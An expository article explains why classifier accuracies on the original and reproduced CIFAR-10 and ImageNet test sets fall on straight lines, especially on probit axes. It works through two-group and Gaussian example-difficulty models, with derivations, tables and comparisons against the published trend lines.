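# Example-difficulty models and why accuracy trends under dataset shift look linear on probit axes

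## The reproduced test sets and the trend that needs explaining

Example-difficulty models are statistical models of how machine-learning systems perform on tests. They assign each test example a single number for difficulty and each system a single number for skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on how far the skill exceeds the difficulty. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) used such a model in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* to illustrate how a pattern in their data could arise. They had made new versions of two well-known image-recognition test sets. Every system they tried scored lower on the new version than on the original, and its original score closely predicted its new one, with a nearly linear relationship between the two.

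A classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Developers fit it to a training set of labeled images, then measure its accuracy on a test set of labeled images not used in the fitting. Accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly.

A classifier's accuracy on a test set matters mainly as an estimate of how often it will be right on further images of the same sort. Statisticians make "the same sort" precise by imagining an unlimited source of images, called a probability distribution, and treating the test set as a random draw from it. Two test sets can come from slightly different distributions, for instance because one group of annotators was stricter than another about blurry pictures. This difference is called a dataset shift.

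The estimate also relies on choosing the classifier independently of the test images, which researchers routinely fail to do. By 2018 the field had been using the same two test sets for almost ten years. Researchers tuned their settings on them, published whatever scored best and built on each other's best-scoring models. This raised the suspicion that some of the reported progress came from fitting those specific images, and the obvious check was to collect new ones.

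### How the new images were chosen

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 tiny color photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and so on), of which 10,000 form the test set. The photographs come from Tiny Images, a much larger and messier collection of 80 million pictures, each 32 pixels square and filed under one of roughly 75,000 nouns. CIFAR-10 left some pictures unused under every noun it drew from. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) used these remaining pictures to build a new test set.

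They first traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword in Tiny Images and listed the 25 most common keywords for each class. The keywords mattered because the most common one for airplanes is "stealth_bomber", so a new set full of ordinary airliners would have been a different test. One author then selected about 9,000 candidates using the instructions given to the student annotators in 2009, and a second author removed the unclear ones. They sampled about 2,000 of the remaining images in the same keyword proportions as CIFAR-10 and removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images. They ran no classifier on the images until the set was finished. The new test set is called CIFAR-10.1.

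ImageNet is larger and harder, with 1,000 classes and full-sized photographs. The labels of its official test set never became public, so most papers report accuracy on its 50,000-image validation set, called the original test set from here on. Recht and colleagues reproduced this set in 2019. Nearly all of its images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the team searched Flickr for each class name, mostly among photographs from the year after ImageNet's last public release in July 2012, and gathered 208,145 candidates. They sorted these by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ordering might use a model trained on ImageNet and so favor pictures that existing classifiers recognize.

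Most of the candidates were unusable. As the makers of ImageNet had done, the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to look at grids of 48 pictures and tick those that showed the target class. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. The team included some original ImageNet pictures in the grids to estimate their selection frequencies too, then drew ten new images per class so that the frequencies matched. They checked the whole set by hand and replaced wrong or duplicate images, repeating this for 33 rounds until nothing more changed. The resulting set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images. There are also two easier versions with other selection rules, but the figures below are for the matched one. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found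 that noise in the selection frequencies had biased the matching. After they corrected for this, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point accuracy drop remained unexplained.

### The drops and the ranking

Recht and colleagues tested 34 models on the two CIFAR-10 test sets and 67 on the two ImageNet test sets. Most were convolutional neural networks, which pass small learned filters across the image, from AlexNet in 2012 to the best systems of 2018. A few older methods without deep learning (random features on CIFAR-10, Fisher vectors on ImageNet) extended the range to lower accuracies. All the models were less accurate on the reproduced test sets than on the originals.

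| Model | Original (%) | New (%) | Drop (points) | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 16 → 14 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 23 → 24 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 | 30 → 30 |
| Random features, smallest | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 | 34 → 34 |
| **ImageNet** | | | | |
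| PNASNet-large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |
| Fisher vectors, largest | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 65 → 65 |

Accuracy drops by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the paper gives a range of 11 to 14 points, which roughly fits the convolutional networks, whose smallest drop is 10.3. The two weakest Fisher-vector models started from much lower accuracy and lost less, 9.1 and 6.2 points.

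These are large losses for an unintended change in the data. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses, fell from 96% to 90% for the best ImageNet model of 2018. That is close to the 89% reached by the best entry in the 2013 ImageNet competition. Random variation in which images were drawn can't explain the losses. With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy extends at most one percentage point either way, and with the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.1 it is only slightly wider.

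The ranking of the models, however, hardly changed. No CIFAR-10 model moved more than four places out of 34, and no ImageNet model more than five out of 67. Models that swapped places usually had nearly equal scores. Rankings also seem to hold under far larger changes of data. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes ImageNot, a dataset built from noisy web images to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything except size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch, they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

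### The trend lines

The results hold more regularity than a stable ranking. Put each model on a plot with its original accuracy on the horizontal axis and its new accuracy on the vertical, and the points fall close to a line, the trend line. The 2019 fits are:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × original − 72.7%

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × original − 20.2%

For CIFAR-10 the 95% confidence interval is 1.63 to 1.76 for the slope and −78.6 to −67.5 for the offset. For ImageNet the intervals are 1.07 to 1.19 and −26.0 to −17.8. Recht and colleagues had already fitted a line to a smaller group of 30 CIFAR-10 models in 2018 and got a slope of 1.62, so the steep CIFAR-10 slope is not due to their choice of models.

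The large offsets are the values the fitted lines would take at an original accuracy of zero, far below that of any model. Within the range of the data, the formulas predict new accuracy well. ResNet-110, which scored 93.5% on the original CIFAR-10 test set, was predicted to score 85.3% on the new one and scored 85.2%. ResNet-152 was predicted to score 66.7% on the new ImageNet test set and scored 67.0%. Four CIFAR-10 models with original accuracies of 97.0% or 97.1% scored between 91.4% and 93.0% on the new images, but each of those figures is uncertain by about a point, so chance may explain much of the spread.

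The intervals for both slopes lie entirely above 1. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test set goes with 1.69 extra points on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.11 on ImageNetV2, so more accurate models lose less accuracy on the new test sets.

### Overfitting to the old test set

The slopes count heavily against the kind of overfitting in which progress is an illusion. If later models scored higher because of choices that happened to suit the old test images, their gains should shrink or vanish on new images, and the slope would be below 1. Instead, the best CIFAR-10 model's lead over ResNet-110 grows from 4.9 points on the original test set to 10.3 on the new one, even though the better model came later and had more years of tuning behind it. As Recht and colleagues pointed out, reusing the test set might still inflate every model's score by about the same amount. That would lower the whole line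 without changing its slope, so the slope can't reveal it. They wrote that testing for it would probably require a new test set from truly the same distribution as the old one.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) came close to running that test in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They pooled all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and repeatedly drew new training, validation and test sets from the pool, which removes dataset shift by construction. On each of 30 draws, they trained 30 variants of each of eight architectures, then compared the variant that did best on the validation set with the one that did best on the test set. Selecting on the test set raised average test accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points, depending on the architecture, and did not change the architectures' ranking. This is very nearly the constant inflation that the 2019 paper could not rule out, but for the architectures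 in both studies, it would have to be some fifty to a hundred times larger to produce the drops on CIFAR-10.1.

Thirty random tries are a weak substitute for a decade of competition among thousands of people, and Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge this limit of random search. But a study of a hundred Kaggle contests, cited in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), also found little overfitting. The organizers of those contests had kept fresh test sets from the same distribution. This finding may hold only for contests with a single score. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), Allouah and Duchi deliberately attacked language-model leaderboards that report several criteria at once, and produced large gaps between reused and held-out scores. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rank models by one number, so the leading explanation of the accuracy drops on them is still dataset shift, meaning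 that the new images are slightly harder on the whole.

### The probit transform

A straight line between two accuracies can't hold over the whole range. The CIFAR-10 formula predicts a negative accuracy on the new test set for any model that scores below 43% on the original. It also predicts only 96.3% on the new set for a model that scores 100% on the original, which is possible but odd, given that the best real model already beat the formula's prediction by almost two points. The ImageNet formula, fitted to the convolutional networks alone, predicts 3.3% on the new test set for the weakest Fisher-vector model, which scored 21.2% on the original, but the model actually scored 15.0%.

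Accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, but a straight line can. A common remedy is to stretch the scale near its ends, as the probit transform does. Let Φ(z) be the share of the area to the left of z under the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probit transform is the inverse of Φ, so for an accuracy a, Φ⁻¹(a) is the point on the horizontal axis with a share a of the area to its left.

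| Accuracy | Probit value | Points gained since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 15.9% | −1 | |
| 50% | 0 | 34.1 |
| 84.1% | 1 | 34.1 |
| 97.7% | 2 | 13.6 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 2.1 |

One probit unit covers 34 points of accuracy between 50% and 84%, but only about 2 points between 97.7% and 99.9%. A one-point gain is therefore a larger probit step when a model is closer to perfect accuracy. Going from 50% to 51% is a step of 0.025 probit units, while going from 97% to 98% is a step of 0.17, nearly seven times as large. This matches how people in the field talk about progress, because the gain from 50% to 51% removes one in fifty of the remaining errors, while the gain from 97% to 98% removes a third. The probit scale also has no endpoints, so a line drawn on it can never predict an accuracy below 0% or above 100%.

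Recht and colleagues replotted their ImageNet results with both accuracies on this scale and found a better linear fit, which also held for the Fisher vector models.

That leaves three things to explain. The first is why there is a line at all. The models differ in architecture, training and age, and there is no obvious reason why two with the same original score should also score about the same on the new images. The second is why the slopes are above 1, which rules out some simple explanations. If every model lost the same number of points on the new images, the slope would be exactly 1. If a tenth of the new images had wrong labels that no model could match, every model would lose a tenth of its score and the slope would be 0.9. The third is why the line is straighter on probit axes, since the probit scale comes from the bell curve and has no evident connection with photographs of cats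 and trucks.

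## How the difficulty model produces a straight line

The earliest answer to these questions is simpler than the difficulty model. In their 2018 CIFAR-10 paper, Recht and colleagues sketched how a line could arise from just two kinds of image, easy and hard.

### Two groups of images

Suppose both test sets mix the same two groups of images, easy and hard, but the new one has a larger share of hard images. If a classifier's accuracy on the easy images is a, its error rate on them is 1 − a. Its error rate on the hard images is κ times as large, and κ is the same for every classifier. If κ is 5, a classifier that misses 2% of the easy images misses 10% of the hard ones, and one that misses 10% of the easy images misses half of the hard ones.

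Let p be the share of hard images in the original test set and q their share in the new one. A classifier's error rate on a test set is the weighted average of its error rates on the two groups:

original error = (1 − p)(1 − a) + pκ(1 − a) = (1 − a)(1 − p + κp)

new error = (1 − q)(1 − a) + qκ(1 − a) = (1 − a)(1 − q + κq)

The classifier enters both expressions only through the factor 1 − a, which cancels when we divide one by the other. The new error is therefore R times the original error for every classifier, where R = (1 − q + κq)/(1 − p + κp). Accuracy is 1 minus error, so

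new accuracy = R × original accuracy + (1 − R)

This is a straight line on ordinary axes. (The last printed step in the 2018 paper leaves out the constant, but the steps before it imply it.) The slope R is above 1 whenever the new test set has more hard images. With κ = 5, and with hard images making up 10% of the original test set and 30% of the new one, R is 1.57:

| Accuracy on easy images | Accuracy on hard images | Original test set | New test set | Drop (points) |
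|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 97.2% | 95.6% | 1.6 |
| 95% | 75% | 93.0% | 89.0% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 50% | 86.0% | 78.0% | 8.0 |

Weaker classifiers lose more accuracy because the shift multiplies errors, and they start with more of them. So two groups of images are enough to produce a line with a slope above 1, without any assumptions about how the classifiers work.

The straight line follows from the assumption about κ, though a slightly weaker one would also be enough. If accuracy on the hard images is any linear function of accuracy on the easy ones, then plotting models' accuracies on one mixture of the two groups against their accuracies on another gives a line. If hard accuracy follows a curve when plotted against easy accuracy, two different mixtures will also give a curve.

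This can happen with real data. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 classifiers on each of several datasets in which one group of images made up about 90% of the training set and another about 10%. They tested the classifiers on the same mixture and on an even one. Accuracy on the rare group, plotted against accuracy on the common group, followed a curve that they call a "moon shape". The curve bent most when the training images contained a misleading cue, such as cats photographed mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. A classifier that relies on the background does well on most of those images and badly on the exceptions. In some cases, classifiers with higher accuracy on the common group had lower accuracy on the rare one. CIFAR-10.1 was not built with any such cue, so this result doesn't refute the two-group story for that dataset, but it shows that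 the story rests on an empirical assumption that can fail.

CIFAR-10 poses a more direct problem. With a single κ, every classifier's error rate should grow by the same factor, but in the 2018 data the factor ranges from 1.7 to about 3, and the larger increases are mostly among the more accurate classifiers. One could fix this by assuming that some hard images are missed by every classifier, but that adds another free constant. The straight line would still fail at low accuracies, because with κ = 5 a classifier that misses more than 20% of the easy images would have to miss more than 100% of the hard ones.

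### Difficulty as a continuous scale

In the ImageNet paper a year later, Recht and colleagues replaced the two groups with a continuous scale. Each image has a difficulty τ (tau), which can be any number, positive or negative. The difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so most images are of middling difficulty and a few are very easy or very hard. Each classifier has a skill on the same scale, written s_j for classifier j. Its chance of being right on an image of difficulty τ is

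Φ(s_j − τ)

where Φ is the function behind the probit transform. This is the classifier's response curve. When difficulty equals skill, the chance is 50%. It is 84% for an image one unit easier than that and 98% for one two units easier, while for an image one unit harder it is 16%. All classifiers have the same S-shaped curve, and a more skilled one simply has it further along the difficulty scale.

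Most image classifiers return the same answer every time they see the same image, so a classifier's "chance" of being right makes more sense as a share of images. Among many images with the same difficulty τ, the classifier gets a share Φ(s_j − τ) right. Images of equal difficulty can differ in other ways, so a given classifier will get some of them right and others wrong.

### Averaging over a test set

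A classifier's accuracy on a test set is the average of its response curve over the difficulties of the examples in the set. This average can be computed as an integral, but there is a shorter way.

By definition, Φ(s_j − τ) is the chance that a random draw ε from the standard normal distribution falls below s_j − τ, or equivalently that τ + ε falls below s_j. So we can picture each attempt at an image as adding random noise ε to the image's difficulty τ and counting the answer as right if the total is below the classifier's skill s_j.

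For an image drawn at random from the test set, τ is itself a normal random number, with mean μ and variance σ². The noise ε is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and independent of τ. The sum of two independent normal numbers is also normal, and its mean and variance are the sums of theirs. Hence τ + ε is normal with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. The chance that it falls below s_j depends on how many standard deviations s_j lies above the mean:

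accuracy of classifier j = Φ((s_j − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

Applying the probit transform to both sides removes the Φ:

probit accuracy of classifier j = (s_j − μ)/√(σ² + 1)

On a given test set, a classifier's probit accuracy is its skill minus a constant, divided by a second constant. On the ordinary scale, accuracy is an S-shaped function of skill.

The derivation does not require one classifier's noise to be independent of another's. Whether two classifiers misclassify the same images or different images of the same difficulty, each one's accuracy is unchanged.

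### From one test set to two

Now give the original test set the mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and the new one μ₂ and σ₂. Write z₁ and z₂ for a classifier's two probit accuracies. Its skill s is the same on both:

z₁ = (s − μ₁)/√(σ₁² + 1)

z₂ = (s − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1)

Solving the first equation for skill gives s = μ₁ + z₁√(σ₁² + 1). Putting this into the second gives

z₂ = [√(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1)] × z₁ + (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1)

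The fraction in square brackets is the slope and the last term is the intercept. Both depend only on the test sets, not on the classifier's skill, so every classifier lies on the same line. The line is exact for infinitely large test sets. With a few thousand images, chance scatters the points slightly around it.

The slope depends only on how spread out difficulty is in each test set. If the new test set has a higher mean difficulty than the original but the same spread, the slope is exactly 1 and the intercept is negative, so every classifier's accuracy drops by the same amount on the probit scale. If difficulty is more spread out in the new test set, the slope is below 1, and if it is less spread out, the slope is above 1. The slope can't be negative, so in this model a change of test set never reverses the ranking of two classifiers.

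Three imaginary classifiers with skills 0, 1 and 2 make this concrete. On the original test set, μ₁ = 0 and σ₁ = 1. The three new test sets all have a mean difficulty of 0.5, but different spreads:

| Test set | Skill 0 | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (μ = 0, σ = 1) | 50.0% | 76.0% | 92.1% | | |
| Harder, same spread (μ = 0.5, σ = 1) | 36.2% | 63.8% | 85.6% | 1 | −0.35 |
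| Harder, wider spread (μ = 0.5, σ = 2) | 41.2% | 58.8% | 74.9% | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| Harder, no spread (μ = 0.5, σ = 0) | 30.9% | 69.1% | 93.3% | 1.41 | −0.50 |

Under the uniform difficulty shift, every classifier's accuracy drops by 0.35 on the probit scale. In percentage points the drops are 13.8, 12.2 and 6.6, so the best classifier loses the least. The gap between the second and third classifiers grows from 16.1 points to 21.7, which gives the line through them a slope of 1.35 on ordinary axes. The slope exceeds 1 because the percentage scale compresses differences near 100%. It doesn't show that better classifiers are more robust to the shift, since all three have the same response curve and face the same shift.

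When difficulty is also more spread out, the weakest classifier loses only 8.8 points, because the wider spread adds some very easy images that even it gets right. The other two each lose about 17 points, because the wider spread also adds very hard images. If the spread grew from 1 to 2 and the mean stayed at 0, the weakest classifier would stay at 50% and the other two would fall to 67.3% and 81.4%.

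The last row is an extreme case in which every image has difficulty 0.5. The best classifier gains 1.2 points there, even though the average image is harder, because the very hard images it used to misclassify are gone. Average difficulty therefore doesn't fully describe a dataset shift, since a test set can be harder on average and still be easier for the best classifiers.

An observed line doesn't uniquely determine the difficulties behind it. The line has two parameters, a slope and an intercept, while the model has four, the mean and spread of difficulty in each test set. We can set μ₁ to 0, because adding the same constant to all skills and difficulties leaves every accuracy unchanged, but three unknowns remain. A slope of 1 fits any spread that is the same in both test sets. An intercept of −0.35 could then mean a shift in mean difficulty of 0.5 with a spread of 1, or a shift of 1.12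 with a spread of 3. To separate these cases, we have to look at which classifiers got which images right.

### What makes the line straight

Because each classifier has only one skill, two classifiers with the same original accuracy must have the same skill, and so the same new accuracy. This alone puts all the classifiers on a single rising curve. The curve is a straight line because the model also assumes that difficulty is normally distributed in both test sets.

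Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, give an example of how far accuracies can depart from a line without some such assumption. They imagine three classifiers, ordered so that on both test sets each one gets right every image that a weaker one gets right. Their accuracies are 60%, 70% and 80% on the original test set and 50%, 90% and 90% on the new one. The middle classifier is 20 points above the line through the other two. The images that the second classifier gets right and the first doesn't make up 10% of the original test set and 40% of the new one, while those that only the third gets right fall from 10% to zero. The new difficulties are therefore bunched in the middle of the scale, which a uniform shift of the old ones could not produce.

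The response curve matters less than the distribution of difficulty. Recht and colleagues call the choice of Φ "somewhat arbitrary" and say that various other simple families of curves lead to the same linear relationship. For most such curves, the relationship is only approximately linear on probit axes, because the noise is no longer normal and so neither is the sum of difficulty and noise. The approximation can be very good, since the logistic curve, another common S-shaped curve, stays within about one percentage point of Φ once rescaled. However, the logistic curve's average over normally distributed difficulties has no simple formula. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) use a logistic curve with normally distributed difficulties to analyze AI systems on software tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and have to compute the averages numerically.

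More generally, whatever the noise distribution, a classifier's accuracy is the share of images for which difficulty plus noise falls below the classifier's skill. If the distribution of that sum on the new test set is a shifted or stretched copy of its distribution on the original, the trend is exactly straight on some scale. When the sum is normally distributed, that scale is the probit scale.

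### Classifiers with unequal response curves

A more serious weakness is the assumption that all response curves are equally steep. One classifier might get nearly every image right up to a certain difficulty and then fail abruptly, while another's accuracy declines gradually. To allow for this, we can give each classifier a steepness a_j (test theorists call it discrimination) and let its chance of being right be Φ(a_j(s_j − τ)).

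The trick with the noise still works. The classifier is right when ε is below a_j(s_j − τ), which is the same as τ + ε/a_j being below s_j. A steep curve amounts to little noise and a shallow curve to a lot of it. The variance of the sum is now σ² + 1/a_j², so

probit accuracy = (s_j − μ)/√(σ² + 1/a_j²) = a_j(s_j − μ)/√(1 + a_j²σ²)

If all classifiers have the same steepness, this only changes the units of the difficulty scale. If steepness differs between classifiers, so does the divisor, and skill no longer cancels in the same way for all of them. A uniform difficulty shift of size d lowers the probit accuracy of a classifier with steepness a_j by a_jd/√(1 + a_j²σ²), which is larger for steeper curves.

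The size of the effect depends on how widely difficulty is spread. The table compares three classifiers, each with an original accuracy of 76.0%, whose steepnesses are 0.5, 1 and 2. It shows their accuracies after a uniform shift of 0.5 when the spread is 1, and after a uniform shift of 1.12 when the spread is 3. The two shifts lower the accuracy of the classifier with steepness 1 by the same amount, which makes the cases comparable.

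| Steepness | Probit drop, σ = 1 | New accuracy, σ = 1 | Probit drop, σ = 3 | New accuracy, σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 68.6% | 0.31 | 65.4% |
| 1 | 0.35 | 63.8% | 0.35 | 63.8% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 60.3% | 0.37 | 63.3% |

Classifiers that were equally accurate on the original test set end up as much as 8.3 points apart on the new one when the spread of difficulty is 1, but only 2.1 points apart when it is 3. The gap shrinks because the classifiers differ only in the noise term 1/a_j², which is small relative to a large σ². A fairly varied group of classifiers can therefore still lie close to a line if the images in a test set differ widely in difficulty.

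If steepness is unrelated to skill, differences in it scatter the points around the line. A systematic connection would be harder to spot, since it could change the slope instead of adding scatter. If better classifiers had shallower curves, they would suffer smaller probit drops and the slope would be above 1 even though the spread of difficulty had not changed, whereas if they had steeper curves, the slope would be below 1.

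Recent evidence on whether response curves are equally steep comes from language models, so it bears on image classifiers only by analogy. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the research nonprofit METR, measured the difficulty of a software task by how long people need to complete it. It fitted a separate response curve to each AI system, with its own steepness. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that, on 11 of 12 measures, using a single steepness for all systems predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than using separate ones. This suggests that the differences in steepness are too small, or too hard to measure, to be worth including. It doesn't prove that the curves are equally steep, because a simpler fit often predicts better when data are limited.

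Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, looked for a difference between older and newer language models. On METR's data, rising skill and a shared response curve reproduced most of the newer models' apparently larger gains on hard tasks. They also examined 66 models' results on 1,055 competitive programming problems labeled easy, medium or hard. They estimated each model's skill from the easy and medium problems and used it to predict its results on the hard ones. Models released from September 2024 onward did somewhat better than predicted, enough to raise a success rate of 18% to about 25%. A slightly shallower curve for the newer models would produce a similar result. So a shared response curve seems to be a good approximation for these models, but not an exact one.

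### Other routes to the same line

Recht and colleagues called the two-group model an "illustrative example" in 2018 and wrote that the Gaussian model "should not be seen as the true explanation". They hoped the Gaussian model would inform later experiments on how test sets vary. Their derivation shows that a small change in the data can lower every classifier's accuracy and still leave the classifiers on a line, but it doesn't involve measuring the difficulty of any actual image.

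Mania and Sra derive an approximately straight line without using difficulties or normal distributions. They assume that a more accurate classifier seldom misses an image that a less accurate one gets right, and that the shift can change the frequency of each pattern of right and wrong answers among any three classifiers, such as "the two better ones right, the weakest wrong", only by a limited amount. From this they derive a limit on how far any classifier can be from a line through two others. The result is looser than the Gaussian one but applies much more widely. They conclude that trends that look straight on probit axes should be more common than the Gaussian derivation alone would suggest.

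*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) also uses normal distributions, but applies them to the images themselves. Each image is a point in a high-dimensional space, and the images of two classes form two round clouds. A classifier separates the clouds with a flat boundary, and the dataset shift moves their centers and changes their width. If the shift multiplies the distance between the centers by α and the width of the clouds by γ, it multiplies each classifier's probit accuracy by about α/γ. For example, bringing the centers 30% closer together without changing the width gives a line with a slope of 0.7. The shift also pushes the centers in a random direction, but with enough dimensions this hardly affects the accuracies.

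This line always passes very close to the point where both accuracies are 50%, the accuracy of guessing between two classes. The Gaussian difficulty model has no such fixed point, and a uniform increase in difficulty lowers every classifier's accuracy, including that of a classifier at 50%.

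## The model applied to CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2

If the new images are harder than the old ones by a constant amount, the difficulty model predicts that every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount on the probit scale. Recht and colleagues published accuracies, rounded to a tenth of a percentage point, but not probit drops, so the drops below are calculated from those accuracies.

### The probit drops

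PyramidNet with AutoAugment, the strongest CIFAR-10 model, goes from 98.4% accuracy on the original test set to 95.5% on the new one. On the probit scale, this is a drop of 0.45, from 2.144 to 1.695. The smallest random-features model, which is the weakest, goes from 83.3% to 67.9%, a probit drop of 0.50, from 0.966 to 0.465. The weaker model loses more than five times as many percentage points as the stronger one (15.4 against 2.9), but about 12% more on the probit scale.

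The table repeats the calculation for a range of models. The average drop is 0.48 over all 34 CIFAR-10 models and 0.35 over the 64 convolutional networks on ImageNet. The last column gives the new accuracy each model would have if its drop equaled the average for its dataset.

| Model | Original (%) | New (%) | Probit drop | New, if the drop were uniform (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10 (uniform drop 0.48)** | | | | |
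| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 0.45 | 95.2 |
| DARC | 96.6 | 89.5 | 0.57 | 91.1 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 0.47 | 89.6 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 0.47 | 84.9 |
| ResNet-110, pre-activation version | 93.4 | 86.5 | 0.40 | 84.8 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 0.44 | 76.4 |
| Random features, smallest | 83.3 | 67.9 | 0.50 | 68.7 |
| **ImageNet (uniform drop 0.35)** | | | | |
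| PNASNet-large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 0.36 | 72.6 |
| DPN-92 | 79.4 | 67.3 | 0.37 | 68.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 0.34 | 66.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 61.2 | 0.34 | 60.7 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 0.31 | 42.6 |
| Fisher vectors, largest | 35.1 | 24.1 | 0.32 | 23.2 |
| Fisher vectors, smallest | 21.2 | 15.0 | 0.24 | 12.5 |

On CIFAR-10, DARC has the largest drop and the pre-activation ResNet-110 has the smallest. Among the ImageNet convolutional networks, DPN-92 has the largest drop and AlexNet has the smallest. The Fisher-vector models have smaller drops than most of the networks, and the least accurate of them has by far the smallest drop.

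Assuming the same drop for every model on a dataset predicts the new accuracies well. On CIFAR-10, a drop of 0.48 gives a prediction inside the 95% confidence interval of the measured new accuracy for 31 of the 34 models, and narrowly outside it for the other three. On ImageNet, a drop of 0.35 gives a prediction inside the interval for 61 of the 64 convolutional networks. Both drops are averages computed from the same data, so these comparisons test whether the drop is uniform, not whether its size could have been predicted beforehand.

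The uniform drop, unlike the two-group model, also explains why error rates grow by a larger factor for more accurate classifiers. In the 2019 data, the error rate of the smallest random-features model grows by a factor of 1.9 (from 16.7% to 32.1%), ResNet-110's by 2.3 and PyramidNet's by 2.8. The uniform drop predicts factors of 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0. A more accurate model's error rate corresponds to an area farther out in the tail of the bell curve. The curve thins out quickly there, so the same step toward the center increases that area by a larger factor.

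### From probit drops to difficulty

The accuracies alone give only a minimum for the shift in difficulty, because its size also depends on σ, the spread of difficulty. Measured in standard deviations of difficulty, the shift is the probit drop times √(σ² + 1)/σ, which is always greater than 1. The average difficulty on CIFAR-10.1 is therefore at least 0.48 standard deviations above the original average. If difficulty is normally distributed, a CIFAR-10.1 image of average difficulty is harder than at least 68% of the original images. For ImageNetV2, the minimums are 0.35 standard deviations and 64%. These shifts are large for test sets built to match the originals, but the estimates hold only if the model's assumptions do.

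Difficulty may vary more among ImageNet's photographs than among CIFAR-10's, in which case the same shift in difficulty would produce a smaller drop on ImageNet. The larger drop on CIFAR-10, 0.48 compared with 0.35, therefore does not show that the CIFAR-10 reproduction was less faithful than the ImageNet one.

### Why the slopes are above 1

On ordinary axes, the published trend lines have slopes of 1.69 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. A uniform drop accounts for both.

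Write z for a classifier's original probit accuracy and d for the drop. Its original accuracy is Φ(z) and its new accuracy is Φ(z − d). Now make the classifier slightly more skilled, so that z rises a little. Each accuracy rises by that small step times the height of the bell curve at the relevant point, which is z for the original test set and z − d for the new one. The height at any point z is proportional to exp(−z²/2), so the ratio of the two gains is

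local slope = exp(−(z − d)²/2) / exp(−z²/2) = exp(zd − d²/2)

This is how many points new accuracy rises for each extra point of original accuracy. It is above 1 whenever z is more than half of d, which holds for classifiers with an original accuracy above roughly 57% on ImageNet or 59% on CIFAR-10. Such a classifier is in the upper tail of the bell curve on the original test set. The harder test set moves it toward the center, where the curve is higher, so the same improvement in skill gains more accuracy.

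| Original accuracy | Local slope, d = 0.35 | Local slope, d = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.93 | 2.39 |
| 95% | 1.67 | 1.96 |
| 90% | 1.47 | 1.65 |
| 80% | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| 70% | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The published slopes are averages over whole groups of models, so a fair comparison has to average in the same way. If each model keeps its actual accuracy on the original test set but has exactly the average drop, an ordinary least-squares line through the resulting points has a slope of 1.75 for CIFAR-10 and 1.15 for the ImageNet convolutional networks. Both are slightly higher than the published slopes but within their 95% confidence intervals, though only just for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 slope is sensitive to the exact drop, and PyramidNet's drop of 0.45 would give 1.70.

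CIFAR-10 has the steeper line mainly because its models are more accurate. They score between 83% and 98% on the original test set, while the ImageNet networks score between 57% and 83%. The CIFAR-10 slope would still be 1.54 if its models had ImageNet's smaller drop of 0.35, and the ImageNet slope would stay below 1.2 even with CIFAR-10's larger drop of 0.48.

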